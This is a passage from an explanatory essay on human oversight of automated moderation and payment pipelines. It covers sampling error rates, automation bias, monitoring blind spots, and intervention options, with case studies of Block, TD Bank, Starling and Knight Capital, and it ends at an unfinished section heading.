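A random sample will usually miss a mistake that is both rare and severe. If one action in a million wrongly suspended someone's account for sharing child abuse material, about six people would lose their accounts each day at 6.4 million actions a day. A daily sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one of these cases, and reviewers would take 11 months on average to find the first. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one on a given day, they would need to check more than a third of that day's actions.

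Stratified sampling, which draws a separate sample from each group of actions, helps when operators know which group the severe mistakes belong to. Suppose a platform takes a million actions a day, of which 10,000 are account suspensions and the rest are post removals. An ordinary sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 suspensions. Even if all 30 were correct, the error rate for suspensions could be nearly 10 per cent. If reviewers instead checked 1,500 suspensions and 1,500 post removals and found no mistakes, they could put both error rates below 0.2 per cent.

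They then have to weight the results by the size of each group. If they find three mistakes among the post removals (0.2 per cent) and 15 among the suspensions (1 per cent), the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.21 per cent. Dividing 18 mistakes by 3,000 checks would give 0.6 per cent, nearly three times the weighted rate.

Language is another way to divide the actions, since a classifier may work well in English and badly in Estonian. The EU's reporting templates require accuracy figures for all 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram supplied them all. X covered seven languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. Checking 3,000 actions in each of the 24 languages would take 600 hours at 30 seconds per action, and would require reviewers who can read each language.

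In risk-based sampling, operators choose the cases most likely to be wrong or to do harm, such as posts that scored just above the removal threshold, decisions under a new rule, or suspensions of accounts with large audiences. Reviewers will probably find more mistakes per hour this way, but they will miss mistakes in cases that nobody thought risky, including posts that a classifier misjudged with high confidence.

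The share of mistakes in a risk-based sample is not a direct estimate of the share in the whole pipeline. Operators can correct for this if they record each case's chance of selection and weight each mistake by the inverse of that chance. A mistake in a case with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten, while one in a case with a one in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000, so a single unexpected mistake can dominate the estimate. It seems wise to keep part of the review time for an ordinary random sample, even if it feels unproductive to reviewers.

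### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals can save reviewers some work, since users choose the cases and explain what went wrong. But users who appeal differ from those who don't. People are more likely to appeal the loss of an account with ten years of photographs than the loss of a comment, which they may not even notice.

Suppose software removes a million posts and 5 per cent of the removals are wrong. Users appeal one in five of the wrong removals and one in 50 of the rest. That makes 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones. If reviewers judge them all correctly, they overturn 34 per cent of the appeals, or 1 per cent of all removals. Neither number is close to the actual error rate of 5 per cent, and both would change if the platform made its appeal form easier to find.

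In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos and reinstated about 8.4 million after further review. Reinstatements equalled 4.8 per cent of removals, but that figure isn't an error rate. It omits wrong removals that nobody reviewed again, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

Appeals also mostly concern content that a platform took down. Someone who publishes a harmful post has no reason to complain that it is still up, and its victim may never see it. Some bodies do accept disputes about content left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one, an independent body certified under EU law where people can dispute platforms' decisions out of court. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the body took disputes about content that platforms had left up, as well as about removed posts and suspended accounts. But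 someone still has to find the post and care enough to bring a case.

### What the EU database records

The action counts come from a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023 under the Digital Services Act. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and file a copy in the database without personal data.

Two fields directly concern human control. One records whether software detected the content, and the other records whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated. A moderator who approved the software's proposal after a glance could produce the same "partially automated" entry as one who studied the post for ten minutes. Neither field records whether the decision was right.

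Outsiders can't judge that because the database excludes the moderated content for privacy reasons. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that this makes the category label the main clue to which kind of rule a platform applied. The current format has 35 fields and 17 categories, and three of the categories are catch-alls. One of these covers any other breach of the platform's terms. It overlaps with the rest because a post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the terms, so a platform can choose the vague label without stating anything false.

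In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) examined 156 million statements from the database's first two months. They found that software both detected and decided most cases, although X reported no automation. TikTok reported over 350 times as many actions per user as X, which is hard to explain by differences in what people post.

A wider study, *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), examined 131 million statements from shops and app stores as well as social media, covering ten days in November 2023. About 99.8 per cent cited the company's own terms rather than the law. At the time, platforms always had to fill in only eight of the 33 content fields.

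In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days with the platforms' separate transparency reports. Meta had reported that automation removed about 47 million posts from Facebook between April and September 2023, or 94 per cent of the total. Yet none of Facebook's statements in the database were labelled "fully automated". The two accounts agree only if "partially automated" includes decisions that software made alone.

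Tessa and colleagues tested whether the database had become more useful by the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They divided the eight months around the elections into three phases, measured trends in the number and speed of moderation actions, and looked for sudden changes. They also compared the last 100 days with the database's first 100. Platforms had described special election measures in their risk reports, but the researchers found no meaningful shift in the moderation that platforms recorded.

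One exception was a peak in September, when LinkedIn acted on comments containing election misinformation about 45 days after users posted them. The researchers could identify it because LinkedIn had used a specific category. Elsewhere, the platforms' average use of the vague category for content outside "the scope of the platform service" fell only slightly, from 42.7 to 41.0 per cent. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

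Some entries were impossible. About 12,000 statements from TikTok gave a moderation date earlier than the post's publication date. X reported that it acted on every post on the day it appeared, and that people made 99 per cent of the decisions. The lack of a visible response to the elections therefore doesn't prove that the platforms did nothing. They may have taken measures that generate no statements, or described real changes too broadly for anyone to notice them.

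The EU standardised the platforms' transparency reports from July 2025, but the mismatches continued. Trujillo and colleagues found in 2026 that TikTok labelled 91 per cent of its statements as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99 per cent of its statements as partly automated decisions about content that people had detected, while its own transparency report gave very high levels of full automation. The two sources therefore contradict each other on how much human review Pinterest does.

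The statements can also arrive late. In the second half of 2025, the median delay between a decision and its entry in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. Outsiders relying on those entries would learn of a sudden fault weeks after it began.

### Content wrongly left up

When a platform leaves a harmful post up, it files no statement, so the database has no record of the decision. The standardised transparency reports help somewhat because they must include recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught. They also include precision, the share of flagged content that broke the rules. The table shows both measures and the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. Trujillo and colleagues compiled these figures for the second half of 2025.

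| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | none | 20.9 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
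| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 30.0 | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 49.0 | 48.3 | 96% | over 99.9% |

These are the platforms' own figures, and nobody can check them against the posts. They may also cover different things. Facebook's precision of 96 per cent is for automated moderation in the EU, while Meta's "more than 90 per cent" is for all removals worldwide in one quarter.

YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 per cent for a system whose recall for user content was almost zero. Both figures can be true because accuracy counts every harmless post that the system correctly leaves alone. If all three YouTube figures describe the same set of posts, about 10,800 in every million break the rules. The system catches about 16 of these, misses the rest and wrongly flags two or three others. It is therefore wrong on about 1.1 per cent of the million posts, and almost all of these errors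 are misses. People or other software may have caught what this system missed, but an operator who saw only the accuracy figure would have been reassured without good reason.

To estimate recall, reviewers have to search the posts that are still up for violations the platform missed. This takes far more work than checking removals. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three violations, which is too few to estimate the rate well. Estimating it to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 checks, or 3,200 hours at 30 seconds each. Operators could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts with middling scores or many views, using the weighting described above.

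### Whether the reviewer notices the mistake

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes this doubtful. A moderator might confirm a wrong removal because the software proposed it, or overlook a threat because the software did not flag it.

Let p be the true error rate and s the share of mistakes that reviewers catch in the cases they check. Each check then reveals a mistake with probability p·s instead of p, so n checks that find no mistakes put the true error rate below about 3/(n·s). If reviewers catch half the mistakes, 3,000 such checks put the error rate below about 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. If they approve everything, s is zero and a sample of any size provides no evidence about the error rate.

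How often reviewers agree with the software won't show whether they are checking its decisions. TikTok reports that 97.6 per cent of its automated removals in the second half of 2025 were correct. A moderator who approved them all without looking would be right 97.6 per cent of the time and might appear careful. Confirming correct removals all day probably also wears down attention in the way Bainbridge described. A more accurate classifier could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

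Operators can measure s by mixing removals they already know to be wrong into the normal queue. If reviewers catch 140 out of 200, s is 70 per cent, give or take six points. Operators can also show the software's verdict to a random half of the reviewers and hide it from the rest. The difference between the two groups' catch rates shows how much the verdict sways reviewers. The planted cases need to resemble real mistakes, since reviewers may spot an absurd removal and still miss a subtle one.

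Reviewers also overturn some decisions that were right. If they do this in a share f of correct cases, the error rate they report will be p·s + (1 − p)·f, and operators can solve for p:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

If the reported rate is 2.4 per cent, s is 70 per cent and f is 1 per cent, the true rate is about 2.0 per cent. If f were zero, the true rate would be about 3.4 per cent. When mistakes are rare, a small change in how strict reviewers are can therefore shift the reported rate as much as a real change in the software.

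Meta, for example, estimates how prevalent different kinds of violating content are on its platforms by having samples labelled. In the third quarter of 2025, its figures for nudity and for violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. An operator looking only at the trend might have blamed the classifier, but Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta gave the same explanation in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) for a further apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent.

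Meta is now starting to use AI for this measurement too, and expects its next reports to reflect the change. AI could label many more posts than people can, which would ease the sampling problem. But if the measuring model resembles the one that enforces the rules, both may misread the same slang or joke, and the mistake would be counted as a correct decision. Reviewers who judge some of the posts without seeing either model's answer could catch errors the models share.

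People may not always be the better judges, though. In one of Meta's tests, new language models were better than its existing automation and human review at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. When a model and a reviewer disagree, the company must decide whose answer to trust, which is Bainbridge's problem again. It can look for outside evidence of impersonation, such as by asking the celebrity, but there may be no equally firm answer to whether a post is harassment or banter between friends.

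### Waves of wrongful removals and account bans

Mistakes that come in bursts can disappear in an average. Meta reported that its false positives, the posts it removed by mistake, more than doubled for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. It blamed a bug and described its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent. The announcement doesn't give the dates or the number of people affected.

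Suppose one removal in ten is normally wrong, and the number of wrong removals doubles for one day while the number of correct ones stays the same. About 18 per cent of that day's removals are wrong, but the average for the quarter rises only from 10 to 10.1 per cent. A quarterly sample of 3,000, with a margin of error of 1.1 points, couldn't reveal the change. Spread evenly over the quarter, the same sample gives about 33 checks a day. Reviewers would then expect to find six mistakes on the bad day instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100 checks a day, they would expect 18 instead of ten, which would probably be enough to make someone look closer.

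Such bursts are more serious when they involve account bans, because a banned user loses everything in the account at once. Bans also make up much of what Meta reports. More than three-quarters of its statements in the EU database for the second half of 2025, at least 177 million, concerned accounts rather than posts. Many of those accounts may have been fake, since TikTok alone reported removing about 148 million fake accounts worldwide in the last quarter of that year.

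Outsiders can't tell from the statements whether a platform removed fake accounts or banned genuine users by mistake, because a justified purge and a faulty rule could produce the same entries. Tessa and colleagues examined a peak on 10 May 2024, when TikTok suspended accounts en masse for operating outside the app's intended use. More than 12,000 of the statements with impossible dates came from that day. These were about 0.1 per cent of the day's total, so TikTok must have filed around 12 million statements, compared with a daily average of 2.6 million. The explanations were too general to show what had prompted the peak. A peak in Facebook's account actions that September was no easier to explain, because the statements cited the same section of Meta's terms as on ordinary days.

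Meta and its Oversight Board have both said they will review account bans, but neither review would catch a faulty rule on the day it starts banning people. In December 2025, Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing bans under policies that no longer existed. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed to examine, for the first time in its six years, how Meta disables accounts.

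## Noticing that a pipeline has gone wrong

Checking a sample of a pipeline's decisions shows how often it makes mistakes, but a new fault may do most of its harm before anyone checks the next sample. To notice faults sooner, operators rely on monitoring software. It stores telemetry from each program in the pipeline, such as the share of payments declined in the last minute, and alerts someone when a reading crosses a threshold.

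Suppose a payment company handles 10 million payments a day, or about 6,900 a minute, and normally declines 8 per cent. Even when nothing is wrong, the share declined varies from minute to minute by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 6,900), or about 0.33 percentage points. A rule that alerts at three standard deviations above normal, about 9 per cent, would still go off by chance about twice a day. A company with 500 charts monitored this way would get nearly 1,000 false alarms a day. Requiring two high minutes in a row reduces that to one or two a day across all the charts, but delays each alert by a minute. Real payments also follow daily and weekly rhythms, so it makes sense to compare each reading with the same hour in earlier weeks.

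### Faults that leave the charts normal

Many faults never cross a threshold. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that operators sometimes already have a signal that would reveal such a silent failure and only need to add a check. In other cases no available signal would reveal it, so they need a new source of evidence, such as human review of the outputs.

Bajaj found that 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent. This figure is a weak guide to how common silent failures are, because a public list omits faults that nobody discovered and probably most crashes that engineers fixed within minutes. Bajaj also counts the UK Post Office's Horizon system as an AI failure, although it was conventional accounting software.

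One reason a pipeline can fail without triggering an alert is that its monitor measures the wrong quantity. Error rates and response times show whether a fraud model is answering, but not whether its answers are right. Accuracy can also mislead. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

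Operators may also measure the right quantity at the wrong level, such as for each account instead of across a group of accounts. Block, which owns the American payment app Cash App, let people open restricted accounts without full identity checks and capped them at $1,000 in 30 days. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), one report of suspicious activity covered $1.6 million, 91 people and 16,811 accounts. The average was about $95 per account, so checking each account's total separately would probably have found nothing unusual.

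A fault that affects only a small share of cases can barely change the overall figure. Suppose an update makes the payment company above decline every payment from one bank, which accounts for one payment in a thousand. All 10,000 of that bank's daily payments fail, but the overall share declined rises only from 8 to 8.09 per cent, well below the threshold. A separate chart for each bank would show the jump within minutes, but the next fault might affect one card type in one country. With 100 banks, 30 countries and five card types, there are 15,000 combinations, most of them with too few payments to judge. Operators have to choose which ones to watch, and they will probably choose those that have failed before.

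### When the true outcome arrives weeks later

The most useful measure of a fraud model is how much fraud it misses, but the cardholder complaints that reveal much of it often arrive weeks after the payment. A chart of known fraud by payment date therefore tends to show the least fraud for the most recent days.

Suppose a model normally misses 500 frauds a day, and cardholders report 10 per cent of them within a week, half within a month and the rest later. A week after a normal day, the bank has 50 reports of missed fraud from that day. If the model deteriorates and misses 1,000, the bank has 100 reports after a week. Operators who compare payments of the same age could notice the change within about a week, because the count is twice what it normally is at that point. Operators who compare the 100 reports with the usual final total of 500 would think fraud had fallen, and even after a month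 the count would only have reached 500. Comparing payments of the same age can also mislead operators, because early reports may rise without any increase in fraud if the bank adds a dispute button to its app.

A model can also get worse without any fault in the software, because the world has changed since it was trained. Engineers call this drift. The inputs may change, as when customers start buying more from abroad, or the same inputs may come to mean something different, as when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases.

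While they wait for outcomes, operators can compare the model's current scores with those from a period when it worked well. A common measure, the population stability index, groups the scores into bands and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) across them, where e is the earlier share of payments in a band and a is the current share. Suppose 90 per cent of payments used to get low scores, 9 per cent medium and 1 per cent high, and the shares are now 85, 12 and 3 per cent. The index is about 0.03, which counts as stable under a common rule of thumb because it is below 0.1, even though the number of high scores has tripled from 100,000 to 300,000 payments a day. Operators therefore need to watch the high scores separately.

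Watching the overall pattern of a fraud model's scores won't reveal fraudsters who have learned to look honest, because the model gives their payments low scores and the pattern hardly changes. Operators then have to wait for disputes or have people investigate some of the low-scoring payments.

### When the monitor fails with the service

A monitor that runs on the system it watches can fail when that system does. This happened at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new quota check in late May to the software that decides whether to accept each request. They released it region by region, but the gradual release couldn't expose a bug in the new code because no policy in use at the time triggered that code. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't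 handle the blanks, and the software crashed in region after region.

Google's engineers were working on the outage within two minutes and had identified the cause within ten. But Google posted nothing on its public status page for about an hour, because the outage had also taken down the systems behind that page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they got no alert about the outage and couldn't measure its effect on their business.

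Operators can detect when a monitor has failed by using a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every minute or so to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. They can also send test requests from another company's network. The heartbeat only proves that the monitor is running, though, and the monitor may still be checking almost nothing.

### How many alerts people can investigate

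Fraud and money-laundering systems also send alerts about individual payments and customers, for analysts to investigate. Suppose 0.05 per cent of the company's 10 million daily payments are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 per cent of the fraud and 0.5 per cent of the honest payments. It correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 fraudulent payments. It also flags 49,975 of the 9,995,000 honest ones, which makes about 54,500 alerts a day, only 8 per cent of them real. In general, if r is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the share of fraud flagged and f the share of honest payments flagged, then

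share of alerts that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Because real problems are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 9,080 hours a day, which requires about 1,300 analysts working seven hours each.

The company can reduce the work by raising its threshold, but it then misses more fraud. The last two rows below illustrate stricter settings.

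| Fraud flagged | Honest payments flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Analyst hours a day | Frauds missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 54,475 | 8% | 9,080 | 500 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 13,495 | 26% | 2,250 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 4,499 | 56% | 750 | 2,500 |

The law doesn't always allow this trade-off. When Block's system used one supplier's data, it raised an alert on a Bitcoin transfer only if the receiving wallet had more than 1 per cent exposure to wallets connected with terrorism. It blocked the transfer automatically only if the exposure was above 10 per cent. The New York State Department of Financial Services objected that sending any amount to such wallets is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to support its thresholds.

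A small staff shortage also creates a large backlog over time. If the company in the example keeps the most sensitive setting but has 1,200 analysts instead of 1,300, it can handle only 50,400 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by about 4,100 a day and passes 120,000 in a month.

### Block, TD Bank and Starling

Regulators have documented how automated monitoring fell behind at several financial firms. The systems that failed did not necessarily use AI. TD Bank, for instance, relied on a vendor's rules, and Starling had a wrong setting in software that compares names.

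Block had about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services. Block had failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect the number of alerts. New monitoring tools, meant to detect more crime, had then added more alerts. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to report it to the authorities. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to begin an investigation and 129 days to file a report. The 129-day average covers only alerts that led to a report, so it doesn't measure how long the others waited.

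Block agreed to pay $40 million in one case and settled another for $45 million in July 2026. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026), Block's terms of service had promised "cutting edge" fraud detection when the company had no consistent system for it.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not monitor most of its transactions. It excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments. The bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering and related charges in October 2024. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* puts the unmonitored share at 92 per cent of transaction volume from January 2018 to April 2024, or about $18.3 trillion. "Volume" here seems to mean the number of transactions, since the International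 Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* puts the share by value at 74 per cent.

*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes how the gap lasted so long. FinCEN found that TD Bank staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH transfers in 2012, but a senior manager refused. An internal review in 2017 correctly found that these transfers were unmonitored. Later reviews listed ACH as covered, although the system covered only international ACH transfers, because the bank never traced which kinds of transaction the system checked. TD Bank admits the facts set out in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account.

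The bank could easily have found this gap by comparing the number of transactions in its accounts each day with the number that entered the monitoring system. This check would not have required anyone to judge whether a payment was suspicious.

The number of alerts also influenced what TD Bank chose to look for. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000. When staff reviewed the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives, so staff could remove countries but not add any. For Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, the bank used rules designed for wire transfers. One rule was triggered only if an account received at least $10,000 in five working days, but Zelle limited senders to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. A single sender could have triggered the rule only by using the whole 30-day allowance within those five days.

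Some warnings did reach the right people. In 2020, an analyst's report on the bank's largest cash customers highlighted a supposed clothing company moving between $8 million and $20 million a quarter. The officer responsible for compliance responded only by asking for the report quarterly instead of monthly. In 2023, tests of a replacement system showed that it would cover far more transactions than the old one. Executives received at least four presentations noting this gap, but FinCEN says the bank began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of it.

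Starling, a British online bank, got too few alerts because of a wrong setting, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). From July 2017, its system screened customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list, those with UK citizenship or residency. Between July 2022 and January 2023, the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. When Starling corrected the setting and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, it got about 48,000 alerts. The FCA fined the bank about £29 million for the screening failure and for opening accounts in breach of a restriction.

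A chart of weekly sanctions alerts would have given Starling's staff a reason to investigate, but Starling kept no figures on how many it received. Staff could have found the fault even faster by entering a random name from the sanctions list as a customer, since there was about a 99 per cent chance that the system would fail to flag it. Starling had no formal method for such tests and no record of running any. In Bajaj's terms, operators could have detected this silent failure with signals they already had.

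The FCA wrote to Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in or have links to the UK. Starling found the wrong setting that caused this nearly two years later. Because of the mistake, at least one person on the sanctions list opened an account.

### AI tools that watch and diagnose

Software companies now sell AI tools to do some of this work, from grouping alerts to making repairs. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage et al., 2026) compared eight commercial products. One, Databricks' Genie ZeroOps, was still in preview. It is meant to trace a failed job back through the data it used, try a fix on a copy of the data and apply it once a user approves. Monte Carlo's product detects unusual changes in data tables but leaves most repairs to people. PagerDuty's agent investigates incidents across many systems,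 but it has no built-in way to check tables or model quality, so another monitor has to detect a data fault first.

The products that could repair the most by themselves required customers to keep most of their systems with one vendor. That is a serious limit for card payments, which pass through several companies. Eshun and colleagues relied on vendors' documents and didn't measure how often any product was right. They also propose their own open-source alternative and scored it on the same chart as the commercial products.

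Measured results are less encouraging than the product descriptions. In OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, Xu and colleagues asked language models to diagnose 335 past failures in three business software systems from more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The best performer, an agent using Claude 3.5, correctly diagnosed about 11 per cent. This shows that access to the records is not enough for a model to find the cause of a failure. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is not a guide to current performance.

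Operators should also ask what kind of test produced an accuracy figure. Zhao and colleagues point out that tests with deliberately introduced faults allow a fair comparison between tools, but don't show how the tools handle faults that arise naturally. Replaying old incidents gives more realistic data, but the people who set up the test already know what happened. A user study can show that engineers use a tool, but not that services recover faster. Only a controlled comparison in live operation measures recovery and harmful side effects, and neither of the two self-repairing systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had one.

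Tests in which every case contains a fault also can't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm on a healthy system. Such false alarms made up most of the alerts in the payment example.

An AI monitor may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a fraud model misjudges 1,000 payments a day, and a second model catches 90 per cent of these mistakes when the two models' errors are unrelated, so 100 get through. Now suppose 400 of the mistakes arise because a supplier has filled in the country field incorrectly, and the second model reads the same field. If it misses all 400 and still catches 90 per cent of the others, 460 get through. Using a different vendor's model wouldn't help, because it would still read the wrong country.

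An AI tool could lose its evidence about a fault and its means of repair together if both depend on the same infrastructure. Zhao and colleagues describe service meshes, software that carries requests between the parts of an online service. A mesh can supply evidence about a fault and carry out changes, such as sending traffic elsewhere, but it can also fail. An AI tool's own repairs also change the evidence available for later decisions.

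To measure how much a monitor's blind spots overlap with the pipeline's, operators can plant faults in a test copy of the pipeline. They might blank out a field, remove a country from a list or delay one supplier's data, then count how often the pipeline makes a mistake that the monitor misses. Some faults should damage the monitor's own inputs, since a test that leaves those intact would miss the country-field problem.

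## Stepping in with holds, overrides, stops and rollbacks

When an alert turns out to be real, operators must decide how much of the pipeline to interfere with. Their options range from holding a single case to returning the whole pipeline to an earlier software version. Larger interventions can prevent more harm, but they also disrupt more cases that were fine, so firms usually let fewer people make them. The times in the table are rough estimates for a payment company, measured from the decision to act.

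| Intervention | Who usually makes it | Time it takes | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one case | An analyst, or a rule that staff wrote earlier | Seconds to apply, hours or days to resolve | The delay to an honest customer |
| Override one decision | An analyst or moderator | Minutes | Whatever happened before the correction, such as a lost sale |
| Change a threshold | A risk manager, often with a colleague's approval | Minutes to hours | Decisions the pipeline has already made |
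| Stop a component | An on-call engineer or duty manager | Seconds to minutes | Actions that have already gone through |
| Restore an earlier version | The engineers who release the software | Minutes for a recent change, hours or days for an old one | Payments, messages and data changes that the faulty version made |

A hold works only when the case can wait. A depot can set a parcel aside and a platform can keep a post hidden until a moderator reads it, but a shopper will not wait at a till for an hour. An override corrects one result but leaves the model unchanged, so the next similar case will probably go wrong too.

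Changing a threshold affects every later case, including many the operator didn't have in mind. In the earlier example of a payment company, a stricter threshold spared about 40,000 honest payments a day from review but let 1,000 more frauds through. Stopping a component means finding something to replace it. If a bank switches off its fraud model, it has to approve everything, decline everything, or fall back on fixed rules or manual review. Restoring an earlier version fixes a fault only if the new version introduced it and the old one still works with the rest of the pipeline.

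### How much time a payment allows

A card authorisation takes about a second, and an instant bank transfer in the EU must complete within ten seconds. An analyst who needs two minutes to assess a payment is too slow for either, so people change rules and manage queues, and seldom intervene in a single payment in progress.

Once a fault has begun, the number of payments it affects depends on how quickly people can change the rules:

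payments affected = faulty payments per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect)

Suppose the company handles 6,900 payments a minute and a fault wrongly declines one in 20, or 345 a minute. If staff take ten minutes to notice, 15 to agree on a response and five to apply it, the fault affects about 10,350 payments. Deciding beforehand who may switch off the faulty rule could cut the 15 minutes to two, which would save about 4,500 of those payments and probably cost less than a better monitor.

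Staff can also set an automatic limit, such as one that switches to fixed rules if declines stay above 20 per cent for a minute, but it will sometimes trigger on an unusual day when nothing is wrong.

### Payments that nobody can recall

After a card payment, the merchant can still cancel or refund it, or the cardholder can dispute it. An instant payment puts money in the recipient's account within seconds, and a fraudster can immediately move it elsewhere. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't simply take it.

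This should change the point at which a bank refuses a payment. Let L be the amount, r the share of it the bank expects to recover after a fraud, and c the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing is cheaper than paying when the probability of fraud is above

c / (c + (1 − r)·L)

For a €1,000 payment with a refusal cost of €20, a bank that expects to recover 80 per cent of a fraudulent payment should refuse when the probability of fraud is above about 9 per cent. If it expects to recover nothing, it should refuse above about 2 per cent. A bank that moved its customers to instant payments and kept the old threshold would let through many payments it should stop.

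With the lower threshold, the bank also refuses more honest customers. If the transfer were slower, the bank could hold doubtful payments for an analyst to review, but in ten seconds it can only approve or refuse them. Wrongly refusing a payment is usually easier to correct than wrongly approving one, because the customer can try again.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS followed written rules rather than a learned model, but it sent orders too fast for anyone to check each one. Knight settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, without admitting or denying its findings.

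According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg.

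A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and no colleague checked the work. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then began filling 212 customer orders with the old code and kept trading after they were filled. It made about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

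Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them collected trades from several sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

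While the orders continued, engineers tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code this restored was safe only with orders that didn't carry the flag. Incoming orders still carried it, so those servers started running Power Peg as well, and the losses grew faster.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would have stopped Knight's positions from growing, though it wouldn't have removed them. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Suppose a needless five-minute stop would have cost Knight $1 million. Waiting five minutes to confirm a real fault would have cost about $51 million. On those figures, stopping made sense if the chance of a real fault was above 2 per cent. Staff couldn't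 have done this sum that morning, but a firm can do it in advance and give someone the authority to act on it.

Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on the Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

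### The Amazon incidents

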